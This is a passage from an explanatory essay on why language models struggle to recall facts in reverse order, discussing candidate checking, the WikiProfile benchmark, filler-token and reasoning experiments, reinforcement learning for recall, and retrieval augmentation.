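Candidate checking depends heavily on whether the shortlist includes the right answer. Suppose 100,000 people are equally likely to be the answer and the model lists 50 of them. The right person is on the list 0.05% of the time, so even with perfect checking the model would answer only 0.05% of the questions correctly. Now suppose the question contains enough clues for the shortlist to include the right person 60% of the time, and when it does, the model picks that person 90% of the time. The model then answers 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the questions correctly.

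The invented biographies resemble the first case, because a birth date and an employer don't help a model guess a person's name. Most real questions are closer to the second. For example, someone asking about a real film usually reveals something about its language, period or genre, and a model can list directors who fit.

Finding the right candidate also seems harder than recognising it. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer to factual questions. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The cue worked about two-thirds of the time when the model had ranked the right token second to fifth, but less than a third of the time when it had ranked that token below the top thousand.

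The models also continued a correct beginning more confidently than a wrong one of the same answer type that had been equally likely beforehand. But when Sok and colleagues had the models search through possible first characters without being given the correct beginning, accuracy barely improved, because the models ranked their own wrong beginnings higher. These results don't separate direct from reverse questions, and a first token can narrow the possible answers considerably, as when a director's name starts with "Daphne".

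### Direct and reverse questions about Wikipedia

Calderon and colleagues measured how much this matters for ordinary facts and recent models. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, asks ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Whether a question counts as direct or reverse depends on the order in which the article states the fact. If an article about Oasis says that the band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" is a reverse question.

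The researchers first tested whether each model had stored the fact at all. They gave it the article up to the point where the second entity appears, and had it complete the statement or answer a direct question. If it was right more than half of the time on either task, they counted the fact as encoded. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. For those facts, they then asked direct and reverse questions without the article. GPT-5's results were:

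| | Direct questions | Reverse questions | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without thinking | 82.9% | 74% | 9 points |
| With thinking | about 95% | about 93% | 2 points |

Without thinking, every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions than on forward ones. With multiple-choice options, reverse questions were easier than forward ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four.

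Thinking raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. The gap shrank mainly because GPT-5 had missed more reverse questions without thinking, and thinking fixed most of the errors of both kinds, about 73% of the reverse ones and 70% of the direct ones. Thinking helped less with obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro recovered about 73% of its misses on facts from the most visited fifth of pages, but only 55% on those from the least visited fifth.

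### Do the models store the reverse link?

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models know the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in reverse. The multiple-choice results are weak evidence for this, because the models could have answered by checking each candidate, which could also explain the results of Lin and colleagues' experiments.

The test for encoding doesn't establish a reverse link either. The text before the gap normally includes the first entity, and the model has to supply the second. Passing the test therefore shows that the model can recall the Boardwalk when given Oasis. If it can't recall Oasis when given the Boardwalk, it has the problem that Berglund and colleagues described.

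The benefit from thinking is similarly ambiguous. In models built for reasoning, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the model had failed to recall, but only 5–20% of those it had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that thinking helps the model retrieve stored facts. Candidate checking would produce the same result, since a model can only confirm that Oasis is the right band if it has stored where Oasis first played. Thinking also made correct answers more consistent across attempts, which is evidence against lucky guesses but not against candidate checking. A better test would be to read the reasoning on reverse questions and count how often the model lists several candidates before choosing one.

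Many of the facts may appear in the training data in both directions. The article about Oasis mentions the band first, but a page about the Boardwalk would probably mention the club before the bands that played there. A model that has read both has learned each direction separately, so it would answer the "reverse" question correctly by ordinary forward recall.

### What thinking adds

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why thinking helps with simple factual questions by comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B with thinking switched on and off. Thinking didn't help more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, so breaking a question into parts can't be the main reason it helps.

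One explanation is that the extra tokens give the model more computation, whatever they say. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. These are the scores for a single attempt at each question:

| | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No thinking | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
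| Normal thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The filler gave most of the benefit, though some of that may not come from computation, since the model may just work better in thinking mode. A single "Let me think." helped less than repeating it many times, which suggests that length matters, but beyond about 2,000 tokens more filler made the results worse. This is compatible with the theorem of He and colleagues, because recalling one fact doesn't require a long series of dependent steps. A model can therefore benefit from thinking without writing down any candidates.

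The content of the model's reasoning mattered more when Gekhman and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of up to 100 attempts was right. They extracted the facts from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, added the rest to the prompt, and switched thinking off. This recovered most of the gain from thinking.

Without thinking, Gemini wrongly answered a question about the tenth king of Nepal with "Jitari Malla". With thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. It also succeeded when the researchers gave it the list without the tenth king, but when they replaced the list with filler, it named the seventh king. Counting up from the first king is a forward route, much like GPT-4's use of verse numbers.

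Gekhman and colleagues found few logical derivations in the reasoning. It tended to contain lists of possible answers, related facts and plans for web searches that the model couldn't run. The lists of possible answers support the idea that models check candidates in practice, but the study didn't look at reverse questions separately.

Relying on recalled facts is risky because some of them are wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was correct and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of this difference arises because hard questions lead to more mistakes in both the recalled facts and the final answers, but a smaller difference seems to remain between attempts at the same question. Candidate checking is vulnerable to such errors. A model that wrongly attributes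 "A Journey Through Time" to another director will find a match and stop looking, as one of Lin and colleagues' models did with the composer Xavier Pendleton.

### Reinforcement learning for recall

Thinking also takes time, and the leading models in WikiProfile could recall 10–20% of the facts only by thinking. Developers could instead train models to recall better through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

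Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason before answering trivia questions, with a reward that depended on the final answer and its format. The model's score on TriviaQA rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, and on Natural Questions, which wasn't used in training, from 30.7% to 34.9%. On the much harder SimpleQA it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. The reasoning became slightly longer but, as far as Ma and Hewitt could tell, no better. The trained model often just reached the right answer sooner.

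Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, applied reinforcement learning to answers given without any chain of thought. Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% relative to its starting level, a much larger improvement than the same models got from a step-by-step prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions. On SimpleQA there was again no real gain.

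The training mostly helped the models give reliably the answers they could already produce occasionally. On Natural Questions, one or two attempts after training were often as good as 16 or 32 before it. When none of 128 attempts before training produced the right answer, the trained model gave it only 6–13% of the time.

Neither study reports results for reverse questions, but this pattern is discouraging for facts a model has learned in only one direction. If the right name is no more likely than any of 100,000 others, the model has about a 0.13% chance of producing it in 128 attempts, so training would almost never have a correct answer to reinforce. Training could perhaps reinforce a better strategy, such as listing plausible candidates and checking each one, which would carry over to other questions.

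### Why scores near zero and small gaps can both be right

Allen-Zhu and Li's models almost never answered a reverse question correctly, while GPT-5 answered 74% correctly without chain-of-thought reasoning. The difference probably comes from the training data. Each fact in the synthetic biographies appears in only one order and has few useful connections to other facts, whereas most facts on Wikipedia appear in more than one order and have more of these connections.

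The two results are compatible, because a complete failure to reverse some facts can produce a gap of just nine points in the average score. Suppose GPT-5 could never reverse a fact that it had read in one order only, but did equally well in both directions on all other facts. Only about 11% of the facts would have to be one-way to lower its score from 82.9% to 74%. The real share may differ, since GPT-5 may reach some one-way facts by other routes and may find some reverse questions harder for other reasons.

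The choice of facts may also have reduced the gap. Calderon and colleagues used a model with web search to check the questions, and discarded a fact if any of its questions was ambiguous or had several answers. This filtering is sensible for a benchmark, but it probably favours facts that are easy to find online starting from either entity.

Another possible explanation is that large models have had more practice at answering questions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, show that this practice can matter a great deal. They taught two copies of a small model the same invented capitals, using only sentences like "The capital of X is Y". Before that, one copy had seen other capitals only in such sentences, while the other had also seen them as questions, commands and short entries. Both copies learned the new facts almost perfectly. But when the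 prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the first copy scored 0.0% and the second 97.7%, although neither had seen this exact format before. Even practice with the wrong capitals raised the score to 63.9%.

All of these prompts gave the country and asked for the capital, as in training. Training on example questions does not seem to transfer in the same way when the order is reversed. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on reverse questions about 50,000 people, and the models still couldn't answer such questions about anyone else. So unfamiliar wording may lower some scores in synthetic experiments, but it is unlikely to explain the failure on reversed facts.

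GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 are no longer the newest models. Their successors may well have smaller gaps on WikiProfile, but this alone wouldn't show that they can reverse what they read, because they might have seen more facts in both orders or be better at finding candidate answers. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to train a current model on new facts in one order, then ask the reverse questions with thinking switched on, varying how many clues each question gives about the answer.

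### Looking the fact up

The most dependable way to answer a reverse question is to put the fact in the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for text relevant to the question and adds it to the context. A word search for "A Journey Through Time" finds the sentence about Daphne Barrington whether the title comes at the beginning or the end. The model then has to reverse a fact in its context, which large models do without difficulty, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

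Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Latent learning* with the small transformer that had scored close to zero on 200 missing reversals. During training and testing, they added the relevant training example to the context along with some irrelevant ones. The model then did very well on the same reversals. Adding only irrelevant examples didn't substantially improve its results, so the extra text alone didn't explain the gain.

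The model also had to learn how to use the examples in its context. When the researchers left out the training sequences that contained a fact and its reversal together, the model scored only about 12% on the missing reversals, even with the right example in its context. This should matter less for large language models, which are trained on many texts that state the same thing in more than one way.

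Lampinen and colleagues point out that retrieval, unlike adding reversed facts to the training data, doesn't require anyone to predict which questions people will ask. But they used what they call an oracle, which always supplied a relevant example. A real search can miss the document, especially if the question describes a film without naming it. A chain of thought can then help by suggesting possible titles to search for, though this works only if the model can produce a good shortlist.

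The retrieved text should also go before the question, since Ok and Lee's models did much better with that order.
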